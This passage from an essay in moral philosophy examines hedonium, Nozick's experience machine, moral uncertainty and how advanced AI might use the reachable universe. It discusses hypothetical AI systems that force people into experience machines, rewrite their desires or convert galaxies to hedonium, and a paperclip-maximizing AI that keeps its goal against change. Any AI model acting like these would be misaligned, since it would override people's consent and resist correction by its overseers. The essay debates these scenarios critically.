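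Yudkowsky applies this to the choices of very powerful agents, who could move people into simulations and replace their loved ones with unconscious imitations. He would object even if nobody ever noticed. He also cares whether people reached a happy state by their own efforts or because a hidden manipulator arranged it. These are judgments about where to "steer the future", so they apply to hedonium directly, without first being claims about one person's well-being. He concludes that turning into a pleasure center in a vat would waste humanity's potential.

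This is a clearer basis for rejecting hedonium than Nozick's case. But while Yudkowsky says that full value needs both parts, he doesn't say how much the joy is worth alone. If it is worth even a little, a vast quantity of hedonium might be worth more than all the discoveries a civilization could make.

Some readers' replies are weak. One argued that if Yudkowsky values discovery for its own sake, then valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is still the final reason, but admitted that this may be true only by definition. If whatever people finally choose counts as happiness, then refusing the pill is also a way of pursuing happiness, and the argument doesn't support hedonium. Another reader doubted that the pill could work, because the mind would search for its accomplishment and find nothing, but the example assumes that the pill does work.

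Hedonists have a better argument, which starts from the screensaver. If unseen beauty is worthless, experience seems to be what makes beauty valuable, and Yudkowsky needs to explain what a real discovery adds when it makes no difference to anyone's experience. Roger Crisp, in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, finds it hard to see why being in the real world matters. Hedonists can also point out that Yudkowsky mostly reports his own values, and that a civilization that valued only bliss could argue the same way for the opposite conclusion.

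Crisp adds that the important question is whether anything besides pleasure increases well-being, in a real or a virtual world. That question suits hedonium better than Nozick's does. Someone can think that reality is unimportant but that two simulated people gain more from their friendship than pleasure. That person might happily enter a shared simulation and would still have a reason to oppose hedonium, which contains no friendships.

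### People as containers of value

A common objection to utilitarianism is that it treats people as containers for something valuable. Peter Singer compared sentient beings, on one version of the theory, to receptacles, where it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can go into another without spilling. Hedonium looks like the result of taking this image literally, because if only the contents matter, we should use the container that takes the fewest resources.

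In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell defends utilitarianism by separating two ways of caring about pleasure. Suppose Bob is in agony. A "utility fundamentalist" wants there to be less pain in the universe, and Bob happens to be where some of it is. A "welfarist" wants to relieve the pain because it is bad for Bob. If they became convinced that the pain was good for him, only the fundamentalist would still have a reason to remove it. Chappell agrees that utility fundamentalism is perverse but says utilitarians need not accept it. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader similarly argues that the objection defeats only impersonal versions of utilitarianism, which don't take what is good for persons seriously.

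A welfarist can deny that hedonium has value only if its pleasure belongs to nobody. A stripped-down reward circuit might produce a pleasant feeling without there being anyone for whom it is good, in which case a utility fundamentalist would still value it but a welfarist would not. But Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, argues that pleasures are states of individuals, so anyone who values a pleasure thereby values the individual who has it. If Wilson is right, hedonium contains individuals, however simple, and a welfarist can want to create it for their benefit.

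The charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable is harder to answer. Chappell imagines Connie, who can save only one of two poisoned people because she has a single dose of antivenom. Since total welfare will be the same either way, she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her indifference is a mistake, and Chappell attributes it to valuing only the total and treating each person as a means to it.

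Seth Lazar finds this diagnosis puzzling. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes his objection that total well-being "just is all the individual well-being taken together", so nobody could value the total for itself and its parts only as means. In Chappell's example, you may not care which foot gets a massage, because you just want the pleasure. Each possible pleasure would be part of what you want, but you have no separate attachment to either. Connie sees the two people in this way. A better utilitarian would value each of them separately and feel torn, even while accepting that the reasons on each side are equally strong.

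This improves the utilitarian's attitude without changing the decision. Chappell says that we may still accept a harm to one person for a greater benefit to others, as long as we regret it for that person's sake. A utilitarian who valued each of us separately could therefore still turn us all into hedonium, while regretting the harm to each person.

Chappell also suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans, and this harm could outweigh the small gain from replacing them with someone slightly happier. But hedonium would bring a much larger gain, which the harm might not outweigh. And a utilitarian who counts thwarted plans as bad apart from any pain they cause is no longer a hedonist.

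An empty galaxy contains nobody whose plans could be thwarted or who could feel regret. Chappell argues that we can't want merely possible people to exist for their own sakes, because there is no one yet to care about, though we can want it for the sake of the world. That makes it harder to present hedonium as a kindness to the minds it would contain, since we don't wrong them by never creating them. The same is true of the poets and scientists of a varied civilization.

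## How much should the intuitions count when we are unsure what is valuable?

People may have to decide what to do with distant galaxies before anyone has settled whether hedonism is true. Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for having to act while unsure which theory of value or ethics is correct.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that we should handle uncertainty about morality much as we handle uncertainty about ordinary facts. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers how likely rain is and how much they would mind getting wet. Similarly, someone choosing between two futures can consider how likely each theory of value is to be true and how good each future would be if it were. Under this proposal, they would multiply a future's value on each theory by their confidence in that theory, add up the results to get the future's expected value,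 and choose the future with the highest expected value.

In one of the book's examples, Charlie firmly believes in hedonism but isn't certain of it. He is offered an experience machine that would make his life only slightly more pleasant, but using it would mean giving up real achievement and friendship. MacAskill and colleagues think he should refuse, even though hedonism is true in the example, because he would be risking a lot for very little. The freebie problem rests on the same reasoning.

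It can be reasonable to give a theory of value a 20% chance of being true, even though such theories are presumably either true in all circumstances or in none. The same goes for mathematical claims. The thousandth digit of pi either is or is not a 7, but until you work it out, it is reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

### From an intuition to a probability

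To calculate an expected value, we need a figure for our confidence in hedonism, and people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine should affect that figure. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

Suppose again that a large majority against the machine is evidence for the value of reality over hedonism by 4 to 1, or by about 2.1 to 1 after a 25% allowance for bias and misreading. You update by multiplying your starting odds by that ratio. If you began undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, your confidence in hedonism falls to 20% without the allowance and to 32% with it. The table repeats the calculation for different starting opinions.

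| Confidence in hedonism at the start | After learning of the refusals | After also allowing for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 32% |
| 90% | 69% | 81% |

The allowance for bias matters less than the starting point, which has to reflect everything else a person knows about hedonism, including the arguments that pleasure has a special claim to be good. Two people with different starting points can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about hedonism.

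Repeating the update for each person who refuses would be a mistake, because the refusals aren't independent. People who refuse share a culture, a psychology and often the same fears about the tank, so the thousandth refusal adds very little to what we learned from the first hundred. If we treated each refusal as independent evidence at 4 to 1, ten of them would make the odds against hedonism about a million to one.

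### Two futures and two answers

Suppose you end up 20% confident in hedonism and 80% confident in pluralism, the view that reality and relationships matter as well as pleasure. Assume for simplicity that if hedonism is true, we should produce the greatest total pleasure. You have to choose whether to fill the reachable universe with hedonium or a varied civilization.

| Future | Value if hedonism is true | Value if pluralism is true | Expected value |
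|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 1,000 | 0 | (0.2 × 1,000) + (0.8 × 0) = 200 |
| Varied civilization | 1 | 100 | (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 100) = 80.2 |

Hedonium wins easily, even though you think hedonism is probably false. But if we first rescale each theory so that the worse future gets 0 and the better one gets 1, hedonium has an expected value of 0.2 and the civilization has 0.8, so the civilization wins just as easily.

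Your confidence in each theory is the same in both calculations, and so is each theory's ranking of the futures. Allowing for bias changes neither result. With 32% confidence in hedonism, hedonium still wins on the original scales, by 320 to 68.3, and still loses on the adjusted ones, by 0.32 to 0.68. On the original scales, hedonium is the better choice for anyone more than about 9% confident in hedonism, but on the adjusted scales that threshold rises to 50%. For anyone between those figures, how we compare the scales matters more than exactly how much the intuitions count.

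Within a single theory, the numbers do have a meaning, which *No Easy Eutopia* defines by gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the other. If extinction counts as 0, the hedonist's scores mean a guaranteed civilization is exactly as good as a 1 in 1,000 chance of hedonium with extinction otherwise. The pluralist's 0 means hedonium is no better than extinction. That is a strong claim, and many people who value friendship and truth would still assign some value to bare pleasure.

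However, these gambles fix only the proportions within each theory. If we multiplied all the hedonist's scores by ten, the hedonist would make the same choices, but hedonium would count for ten times as much in the expected value. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies the method to artificial agents, gives the example of recording one theory's values in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils". The theory with the smaller unit then gets undue weight because its numbers are larger.

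### Can we compare the theories at all?

Skeptics think there is no fact about how much a unit of value on one theory is worth on another. The philosopher James Hudson gave pleasure and self-realization as an obvious example of goods that nobody could compare. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Rebecca, who is evenly divided between a theory on which only pleasure makes a life good and one on which only self-realization does. She can choose a life of perfect pleasure, a life of perfect self-realization, or a compromise with one less cocktail on the beach than the first and one less morning of contemplation than the second. The compromise is clearly the sensible choice. This shows only that we can weigh such goods in easy cases like this one, where almost any way of comparing them would favor the compromise.

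If the skeptics are right, we could act on the theory we think most likely, which here means choosing the civilization. But the result depends on how we count theories. Suppose we are 80% confident in pluralism and 20% confident in hedonism, and we divide pluralism evenly into five versions that differ slightly about the importance of friendship. Each version gets 16%, so hedonism becomes the most likely single theory, and under this rule we would build hedonium even though it is the worse choice according to all five versions of pluralism. We could avoid this problem by choosing the future that is most likely to be best. But that rule doesn't account for how much is at stake, so a 51% chance of a trivial improvement would outweigh a 49% chance of a disaster.

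### Giving every theory the same scale

Another approach is to set every theory's scale by a common rule. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, as in the 0-to-1 calculation. He compared this to counting each voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voter feels.

Andrew Sepielli objects that the choice of rule is arbitrary. The economist Amartya Sen had similarly objected to scaling people's preferences from 0 to 1, because we could just as fairly set each person's worst option at 0 and make the values of all their options add up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average. They show that equal variance gives theories equal influence under two precise definitions of equal influence.

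These rules can disagree about hedonium. Suppose there are ten possible futures. The hedonist values hedonium at 1,000 and the other nine futures at 1 each. The pluralist values five varied futures at 100 each, and hedonium and the other four at zero. For each rule, the table shows the gain from choosing hedonium if hedonism is true, multiplied by 0.2, and the gain from choosing a varied future if pluralism is true, multiplied by 0.8. The last column repeats the calculation for a hundred futures, half of them good for the pluralist.

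| Rule | Ten futures | A hundred futures |
|---|---|---|
| Worst at 0, best at 1 | Civilization wins, 0.8 to 0.2 | Civilization wins, 0.8 to 0.2 |
| Worst at 0, all values add up to 1 | Hedonium wins, 0.2 to 0.16 | Hedonium wins, 0.2 to 0.016 |
| Equal variance | Civilization wins, 1.6 to 0.67 | Hedonium wins, 2.01 to 1.6 |

The hedonist finds one future wonderful and all the rest nearly worthless. A rule that gives every theory's values the same spread has to stretch the hedonist's scale, and the stretch grows as we add more nearly worthless futures. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is very sensitive to how we divide up the options, and that it needs some principle for weighting them. Without one, we could reverse the verdict on hedonium by describing the alternatives in more detail.

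They also recommend equal variance only for theories that can't be compared. Where comparison is possible, they think any rule of this kind gets some cases wrong. For example, a world might contain 100 humans and 800 animals, with each animal worth half as much as a human. Someone who valued only the humans and comes to value the animals too should think the world contains 500 units of value instead of 100. But a rule that gives both views the same range implies that the humans are together worth only 20 units after the change of mind. Similarly, someone who gives up hedonism because friendship matters as well as pleasure may reasonably conclude that more is at stake in human life than they believed, not that pleasure matters less.

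### Looking for a shared unit

The remaining approaches use the content of the theories. Common ground accounts match the scales at something that is valuable on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who isn't sure whether pleasure, artistic and scientific accomplishment, or both are valuable. He knows how he would trade one against the other if both were valuable, and he uses that exchange rate to compare the theory that only pleasure is valuable with the theory that only accomplishment is. This seems reasonable, and many people who are undecided about hedonism could do the same.

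Pleasure is the obvious common ground for comparing the two theories' scores for these futures. The original scores make sense if the pleasure in the varied civilization is worth 1 on both theories, and the pluralist adds 99 for its friendships, discoveries and contact with reality. But both theories also agree that the civilization as a whole is good. If we instead set its total value at 100 on both, hedonium becomes worth 100,000 on hedonism, and its expected value is 20,000 against the civilization's 100. Anyone more than 0.1% confident in hedonism should then choose hedonium. Common ground therefore doesn't settle how to compare the theories if they agree on more than one thing and each point of agreement gives a different exchange rate.

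MacAskill and colleagues favor a universal scale, on which value is a quantity like mass. Two physical theories can assign an object different masses without a special rule for converting one theory's kilograms into the other's, and perhaps theories of value can assign hedonium different values in the same way. This explains how a comparison between theories could be correct, but not which comparison is. They advise treating hedonism with a large unit and hedonism with a small unit as different theories, and dividing our confidence between them.

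If we divide our confidence between theories, the result can depend on whose units we use. Suppose you think a hedonist's unit is equally likely to be worth one pluralist unit or a hundredth of one. In pluralist units, hedonium wins by 101 to 80.1. In hedonist units, each pluralist unit is worth either 1 or 100, and the civilization wins by about 4,040 to 200. Your opinion about the exchange rate is the same in both cases, but averaging favors the theory whose unit is uncertain, because the larger possible value dominates the average. You would need a view about the size of each theory's unit, not only the ratio between them.

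*Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) concludes that we can't argue straightforwardly from moral uncertainty to practical advice, partly because people can reasonably compare theories in different ways. This problem applies to hedonium, because the argument that we should build it even if hedonism has only a small chance of being true assumes a particular way of comparing theories. So does the argument that hedonism is too unlikely to matter.

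### When a mixed future is best

We could avoid some of this difficulty if one future were nearly the best on both theories. Whether such a future exists depends mostly on how quickly each kind of value grows as we devote more resources to it.

Suppose hedonium gets 99% of the resources and the varied civilization gets 1%. If the pluralist thinks value grows in proportion to resources, that 1% secures only 1% of what the pluralist wants. But the pluralist may expect diminishing returns, so that the first few million inhabited worlds matter much more than the next few million. In the table, "diminishing returns" means the first 1% of resources secures 90% of the value.

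| Future | Expected value, original scales | Expected value, 0-to-1 scales |
|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 200 | 0.2 |
| All varied civilization | 80.2 | 0.8 |
| 99% hedonium, no diminishing returns | 198.8 | 0.21 |
| 99% hedonium, diminishing returns | 270 | 0.92 |

If returns diminish, the mixture is better than both pure futures on either scale, so we wouldn't need to decide between the scales. Otherwise, a mixture's value always falls between the values of the two pure futures, and the best choice is to devote all resources to one of them.

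*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a more lopsided compromise, in which 99.99% of resources go to digital minds that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans can, and 0.01% go to humans. A utilitarian who cares only about total well-being would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because even 0.01% would make people astronomically rich by present standards. According to *Better Futures*, Forethought's series of essays about how good the future could be, about 20 billion galaxies are within our reach, so a hedonist who left the whole Milky Way to a varied civilization would lose about one part in 20 billion of the possible pleasure.

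Mixtures do less well if pluralists don't accept diminishing returns. Forethought argues that many people who think value has an upper limit should still treat it as proportional to resources in practice. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is vastly larger than the part we can reach, our share is too small for diminishing returns to be noticeable. The argument doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the difference humanity makes, but Forethought finds that view hard to defend on other grounds.

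A mixture also fails if the pluralist thinks hedonium is bad, rather than merely empty. Forethought considers a view on which good and bad things are added up separately, and the two totals have limits of equal size. If one flourishing solar system gets halfway to the upper limit, then one solar system's worth of bad things gets halfway to the lower one. A civilization spread over 10²² stars would then lose half its possible value if just one of its solar systems went wrong. A pluralist who held this view and thought hedonium was as bad as friendship is good could not accept even a tiny share of hedonium.

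Another compromise is to change what the minds are like instead of dividing up the galaxies. Suppose giving every blissful mind real friends and some knowledge of its surroundings reduced its pleasure by 5%, and a pluralist valued the result at 90. Its expected value on the original scales would be 262, compared with 200 for pure hedonium, and it would also beat pure hedonium on the 0-to-1 scales. Rebecca's choice is a smaller version of this one. If the change halved the pleasure, however, pure hedonium would win on the original scales, by 200 to 172. The two options are equal on those scales when the loss of pleasure is 36%.

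On the efficiency argument for hedonium, the loss would probably be much greater, because memory, perception and company use a lot of resources and aren't needed for happiness. But if Armstrong is right that real happiness requires memories and a world to respond to, even a hedonist would have to devote resources to most of what a friendship needs.

### Should an unlikely theory decide everything?

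Many people will object to letting a theory we think is probably false determine what we do with the universe. The objection gets stronger as the numbers get more extreme. Suppose you are only 0.1% confident in hedonism, but hedonium is worth 1,000,000 if hedonism is true. Its expected value is then 1,000, about ten times that of the varied civilization, so maximizing expected value means building it even though you are 99.9% sure it would be worthless.

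Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. In the book's example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. 1% of infinity is still infinity, so by this reasoning he should let ten people die. The philosopher Brian Weatherson distrusts any argument that commits us to acting as if a view were right just because we admit it has some chance of being right.

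MacAskill and colleagues reply that large stakes should count when we are unsure what is valuable, because they count when we are unsure about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. It would have been absurd to say that the end of the world should count for less because it was unlikely. MacAskill and colleagues accept that extreme cases are a serious problem, but point out that the problem also arises with factual uncertainty. Anyone who gives a tiny probability to an infinitely good heaven faces it, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

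The reply shows that we can't dismiss hedonium just because it would decide the matter even if hedonism is probably false, but it is less successful in defending the original scores. Teller's colleagues could measure both a successful test and a burning atmosphere in human lives, so they knew how much worse the disaster would be. A hedonist who values hedonium at 1,000,000 is only comparing it with other futures on the assumption that hedonism is true. Until we have a good reason to compare that number with the pluralist's, it doesn't show that more is at stake if hedonism is true than if pluralism is.

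Pluralists can also claim enormous stakes. Some people believe that no amount of bare pleasure could make up for the loss of all love and understanding. If we represent that belief by an infinite value, even a small chance that it is right outweighs any finite quantity of hedonium. Once both sides claim infinite stakes, we can't use expected value to decide between them, as MacAskill and colleagues say of Doug's case.

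*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticizes using expected value to make decisions under moral uncertainty and proposes non-fanatical alternatives, treating the problem like that of combining the welfare of different members of a society. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explore what would happen if a representative of each theory negotiated over the decision. Under the standard mathematical solution for bargaining, multiplying all of one party's scores by a thousand doesn't change the deal. The hedonist's representative would therefore gain nothing by raising hedonium's score from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and all their other scores in the same proportion.

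## Should the intuitions limit how advanced AI uses the future?

In calculations about moral uncertainty, people's refusal to plug in counts as evidence about what is valuable. But the people who refuse would also have to live in whatever future someone chooses, or be replaced by it. That may entitle them to a say in the choice, whether or not they are right about the value of reality and pleasure.

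### Evidence and claims

Intuitions about the experience machine can limit what others may do in two ways. They can be evidence about what is valuable, and they can express the will of people with a claim to be heard. The second way doesn't depend on the first. If a patient refuses an operation because of a superstition about hospitals, her refusal is almost no evidence about whether the operation would help her, but the surgeon still may not operate, because it is her body.

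Debunking explanations mainly weaken refusals as evidence. If status quo bias caused every refusal, the refusals would give us no evidence about the value of reality, but people would still have refused. However, someone who refuses because they expect the machine to break, as some of Weijers's students did, has not refused the machine on offer. The right response is to explain the offer better and ask again, as a surgeon would with a patient who had misunderstood the risks.

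Evidence and claims also differ in scope. If friendship is valuable, it is valuable everywhere, so evidence of its value is relevant even to distant galaxies. A claim covers only what the claimant has a stake in, so your refusal protects you from being put in the machine but doesn't entitle you to keep your neighbor out of one.

| Proposed use of AI | Who has a claim against it | What is left if we debunk the intuition |
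|---|---|---|
| Plugging people in against their will | Everyone who refuses | The whole claim |
| Altering people's desires so that they agree | Everyone who would refuse the alteration | The claim, unless later agreement cancels it |
| Filling empty galaxies with hedonium | No inhabitants, but perhaps anyone with a share in the galaxies | Very little |

### Plugging people in against their will

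If an AI moved everyone into perfect experience machines overnight, nobody would notice and everyone would be happier. Hedonistic utilitarians usually oppose force for practical reasons. Michael St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, accepts several of these: we are rarely sure what would make someone happier, ignoring people's consent tends to turn out badly for them, and it destroys the trust that cooperation needs. These are good reasons to restrain a human government, but they have much less force against an AI that makes no mistakes and leaves nobody outside to feel betrayed. A hedonistic utilitarian would have to approve of what the AI did, or object only that hedonium would have produced happiness more efficiently.

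Many people would add a moral rule against forcing anyone, whatever the benefits. St. Jules finds such a rule odd if plugging in would be better for the person, since we would be withholding a benefit from them supposedly out of respect for them. But authority over your own life need not be a benefit to weigh against others. A hedonist can therefore believe that the machine would be best for you and that nobody may force you into it.

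The same authority protects the minority of people who want to plug in. Forethought warns that a future majority could ban things that a minority values highly but the majority doesn't care for, and compares this with the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. If hedonism is true, a ban on experience machines could be among the most harmful laws in history. People who rely on a right to refuse the machine can hardly support banning it just because they find it distasteful.

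### Altering people's desires so that they agree

An AI that had to respect people's refusals could try to change their minds instead. St. Jules adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines being married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove these attachments and leave him wanting only to learn about the world. He would abandon everyone he loves, spend his days reading science, and be happier for the rest of his life.

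Unlike Nozick's machine, the pill deceives nobody, since Arneson would know what he had left behind and would no longer care. Hedonism favors the pill if it brings enough extra pleasure. A desire theory that simply adds up satisfied desires also favors it, because the new desires are easier to satisfy. The philosopher John Rawls objected that such theories treat us as "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a more satisfying life.

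St. Jules denies that we may force the pill on Arneson because he would be glad afterward that he had taken it. Forcing it on him goes against his wishes at the time, even though he later approves, while leaving him alone respects his wishes throughout, because the desires that would have approved never exist. Stopping a teenager from ruining his health is different, since at fifty he will want to be healthy whether or not we stepped in.

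This argument rules out too much as it stands. A child who hates piano practice may come to love music only because her parents insisted, and we usually think her later gratitude counts for something. The difference may be that piano lessons give her a new ability and leave her free to decide later that they were a waste of time. Arneson's pill determines in advance how the person who takes it will judge it. An AI that made people want only bliss would similarly take away their ability to reconsider.

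St. Jules also considers a compromise where altering someone's desires is justified only if the gain in happiness is large enough. He rejects it because it still imposes our values on other people. The compromise would also do little to protect them from a hedonium project, whose promised gains would exceed any modest threshold.

Agreement that an AI has engineered is also worthless as evidence, because people would agree whether or not hedonism was true. Forethought suggests that future people could even engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Their contentment then wouldn't show that the future had gone well.

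### Settling empty galaxies

An uninhabited galaxy has nobody in it to force or manipulate, but people on Earth might still claim a share of it as a common inheritance. Dividing the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach among 8 billion people would give each person about two and a half. Someone who disliked hedonium could keep it out of their own galaxies but couldn't veto what a hedonist did with theirs. Forethought raises equal division as one possibility, but asks what it would leave for future generations and digital people. It also notes that some owners might waste their share or use it to do harm.

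If claims don't settle the matter, we have to rely on evidence, so debunking makes the most difference here. Hedonists also have their best argument here. Building hedonium in an empty galaxy would hurt no one and would create an astronomical amount of happiness. If our distaste for it is only a bias, it gives us no good reason to forgo that happiness. Forethought points out that, on a hedonist view, even a future rich in achievement, beauty and friendship could be a "tremendous waste of resources".

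Forethought also explains why ordinary intuitions may be a poor guide to such a future. Theories of well-being mostly agree about everyday life, because philosophers designed them to fit the same judgments about it. They disagree about unfamiliar cases, just as many curves can pass through the same few points and then separate. This disagreement is a reason to be unsure about hedonism as well as its rivals. A hedonist can use it to cast doubt on our reaction to hedonium, but the belief that bare pleasure would be just as good without a person's life around it also goes far beyond anything we have experienced.

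Comparing every future with the best possible one can also distort our judgment. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best one's value may sound barren, even though it could be as good as our own world without the harm and pain.

### Would anything be lost if the galaxies stayed empty?

The hedonist's argument assumes that creating happy beings is good. Bramble (2023) denies this in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Bramble thinks its supporters mainly want to create enormous numbers of happy beings, because they believe each one makes the world better in itself. But creating someone doesn't make them better off, since they would otherwise never have existed. In Bramble's view, sacrificing the interests of living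 people to populate the far future is "to forgo helping some people in order to help nobody".

Bramble imagines a wand that creates trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody can ever contact them. If you put the wand down without using it, you don't seem to have done anything bad. This is very close to the choice about empty galaxies, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the new beings are poets or hedonium. Bramble has elsewhere defended hedonism about well-being, so even someone who thinks only pleasure is good for us may see no reason to build hedonium.

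Longtermists reply that human extinction seems terrible even apart from the deaths it would cause. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the greater difference is between the two wars. Bramble answers that extinction would be deeply sad because it would cut the human story short, and that we mistake this sadness for badness. Bramble argues that it is also sad when an old woman dies without friends or relatives and someone throws away her treasured possessions, but that this makes nothing worse. Bramble sees nothing to regret if a future humanity has achieved everything it can and everyone contentedly agrees to have no more children.

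Longtermists also argue from symmetry. Almost everyone thinks it is bad to create a being whose life will be nothing but agony, so it should be good to create a happy one. Bramble accepts the symmetry and concludes that creating the miserable being is not bad in itself. Bramble thinks anyone willing to do it would have a dreadful character and an urgent reason to change, and that the being's suffering would be terrible once it existed. This is hard to accept as a guide to what AI should do. If automated probes were about to fill a galaxy with suffering, we would want to stop them because of what the victims would go through, regardless of anyone's character.

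The intuition about the wand needs the same scrutiny as the refusal to plug in. Forethought cites research in which people's willingness to pay for good causes often barely changes with the size of the benefit. Putting down the wand may seem harmless partly because nobody can picture trillions of lives. Bramble thinks the chance that new happy beings add value is too low to be worth taking into account, but a few disputed cases can't support that much confidence.

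Bramble still wants humanity to survive. He argues that people who understand humanity's history and respond to it with appropriate feeling will want progress in art, science and morality to continue, and that we have strong reasons to be such people. This could justify spreading a varied civilization to other galaxies, but it doesn't support hedonium, which would not continue any of that progress.

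### One galaxy for us and the rest for pleasure

Bostrom has proposed a compromise between hedonism and human survival. In *Superintelligence*, he considered telling an AI to find out what is objectively right and then do it. If hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be right, the AI would probably replace us with hedonium. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom suggested letting the AI convert almost the whole accessible universe but keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium, so the result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms". Bostrom was inclined to prefer this option, and thought that someone could prefer it while still giving morality great weight.

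Häggström strongly disagrees. He argues that the decision affects only the Milky Way, so other galaxies are irrelevant to whether it is right. He supposes that the preserve might support 10²⁴ thriving beings, while hedonium in the same space might support 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Bostrom would then be giving up a billion trillion happier beings for each one in the preserve, which Häggström thinks would be far worse than every immoral act ever committed on Earth. He compares defending this loss as a small fraction of the total to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

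Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference and might even give in to the argument about fractions. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) calls the proposal an "astonishing compromise" between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

The objection succeeds if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, as Bostrom's scenario supposes. A hedonistic utilitarian cares about the amount of pleasure lost, and a tiny fraction of an astronomical total is still astronomical. But the comparison with murder fails for anyone who thinks existing people have claims. A murder victim has a life and wants to keep it. The hedonium minds that the preserve prevents would never exist, so it takes nothing from them, whereas filling the Milky Way with hedonium would require killing us.

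People's refusal to plug in supports the preserve much more strongly than it supports the rest of the plan. Inside the Milky Way, the refusal matters because it expresses the will of people who would otherwise lose their lives to hedonium, and it matters just as much if bias produced it. In the other galaxies, it matters only as evidence against hedonism. That evidence is modest, but Bostrom's plan gives it no weight there. By accepting the plan, someone who thinks hedonism is probably false would devote almost everything to a theory they reject.

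They might still agree to this as part of a bargain. Forethought describes a similar division between a majority who want a pleasant common-sense utopia and a minority of total utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being. The majority take the Milky Way, the utilitarians take every other galaxy, and both groups get nearly everything they want. Like other mixed futures, this one works only if one side can get nearly everything it wants from a small share of the resources.

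Bargaining over galaxies also invites threats, since someone could threaten to create suffering unless a hedonist handed over resources. Forethought calculates that if people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, the future would lose about 2% of its value, assuming suffering counts as much as happiness. If it counts a hundred times as much, the harm would outweigh all the happiness the other 99% could produce.

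### Keeping the options open

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's series, would rather postpone the choice. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, so committing to any particular vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that can guide itself toward a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection.

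MacAskill suggests several ways of gaining time:

- Countries could restrict large-scale use of space resources, or require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system to claim them.
- Major new laws and institutions could expire unless people renewed them, perhaps every 20 years. The agreements that founded the satellite network Intelsat were temporary, and the permanent ones took effect about nine years later.
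- Governments could slow the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, so that people and institutions have time to respond.

Waiting favors neither hedonism nor its rivals in principle, but it does mean not building hedonium yet. The best reason to wait is that wrongly delaying hedonium is easier to correct than wrongly building it. A varied civilization that becomes convinced of hedonism can still turn other galaxies into hedonium, but if hedonium has already replaced everyone, nobody capable of noticing the mistake is left.

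If hedonium would last for ten billion years, waiting a century to make it would lose about one hundred-millionth of the pleasure, plus whatever could have been produced in galaxies that moved out of reach in the meantime. Häggström's objection applies here too, because that is still an enormous amount of pleasure. But a hedonist who isn't certain of the theory, or of how to produce real pleasure, should usually accept so small a loss to avoid filling the universe with something worthless.

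AI developers would also have to avoid giving AI a fixed goal before the reflection is over. Häggström gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible and that considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It evaluates the change by its current goal and, because switching would mean fewer paper clips, keeps that goal. An AI built to maximize pleasure would probably reject the case for friendship for the same reason. Häggström allows that an AI might change its goal if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, but he doubts that there are. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds that reducing complex requirements to one simple measure always leaves out many that nobody has stated.

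MacAskill would like AI to be unsure about morality and to aim at whatever is good, because an AI with a sound way of thinking about ethics could correct its own mistakes. He doubts that companies will build such an AI, since they want models that make predictable moral judgments. It might also be harder to keep under human control.

Reflection may not produce agreement either. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral truths, they see little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach exactly the same view. Keeping options open is therefore a good policy for now, but eventually people will have to decide while they still disagree.

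### Whose intuitions count?

The experiments on the experience machine are a poor basis for such a decision, mainly because the participants were not a random sample of humanity. Most came from English-speaking countries, and Inglis, who surveyed people in China, asked a different question. The small samples are a lesser problem. In Weijers's study, 84% of students refused Nozick's machine, and the margin of error from chance alone is about eight percentage points, which would still leave a large majority.

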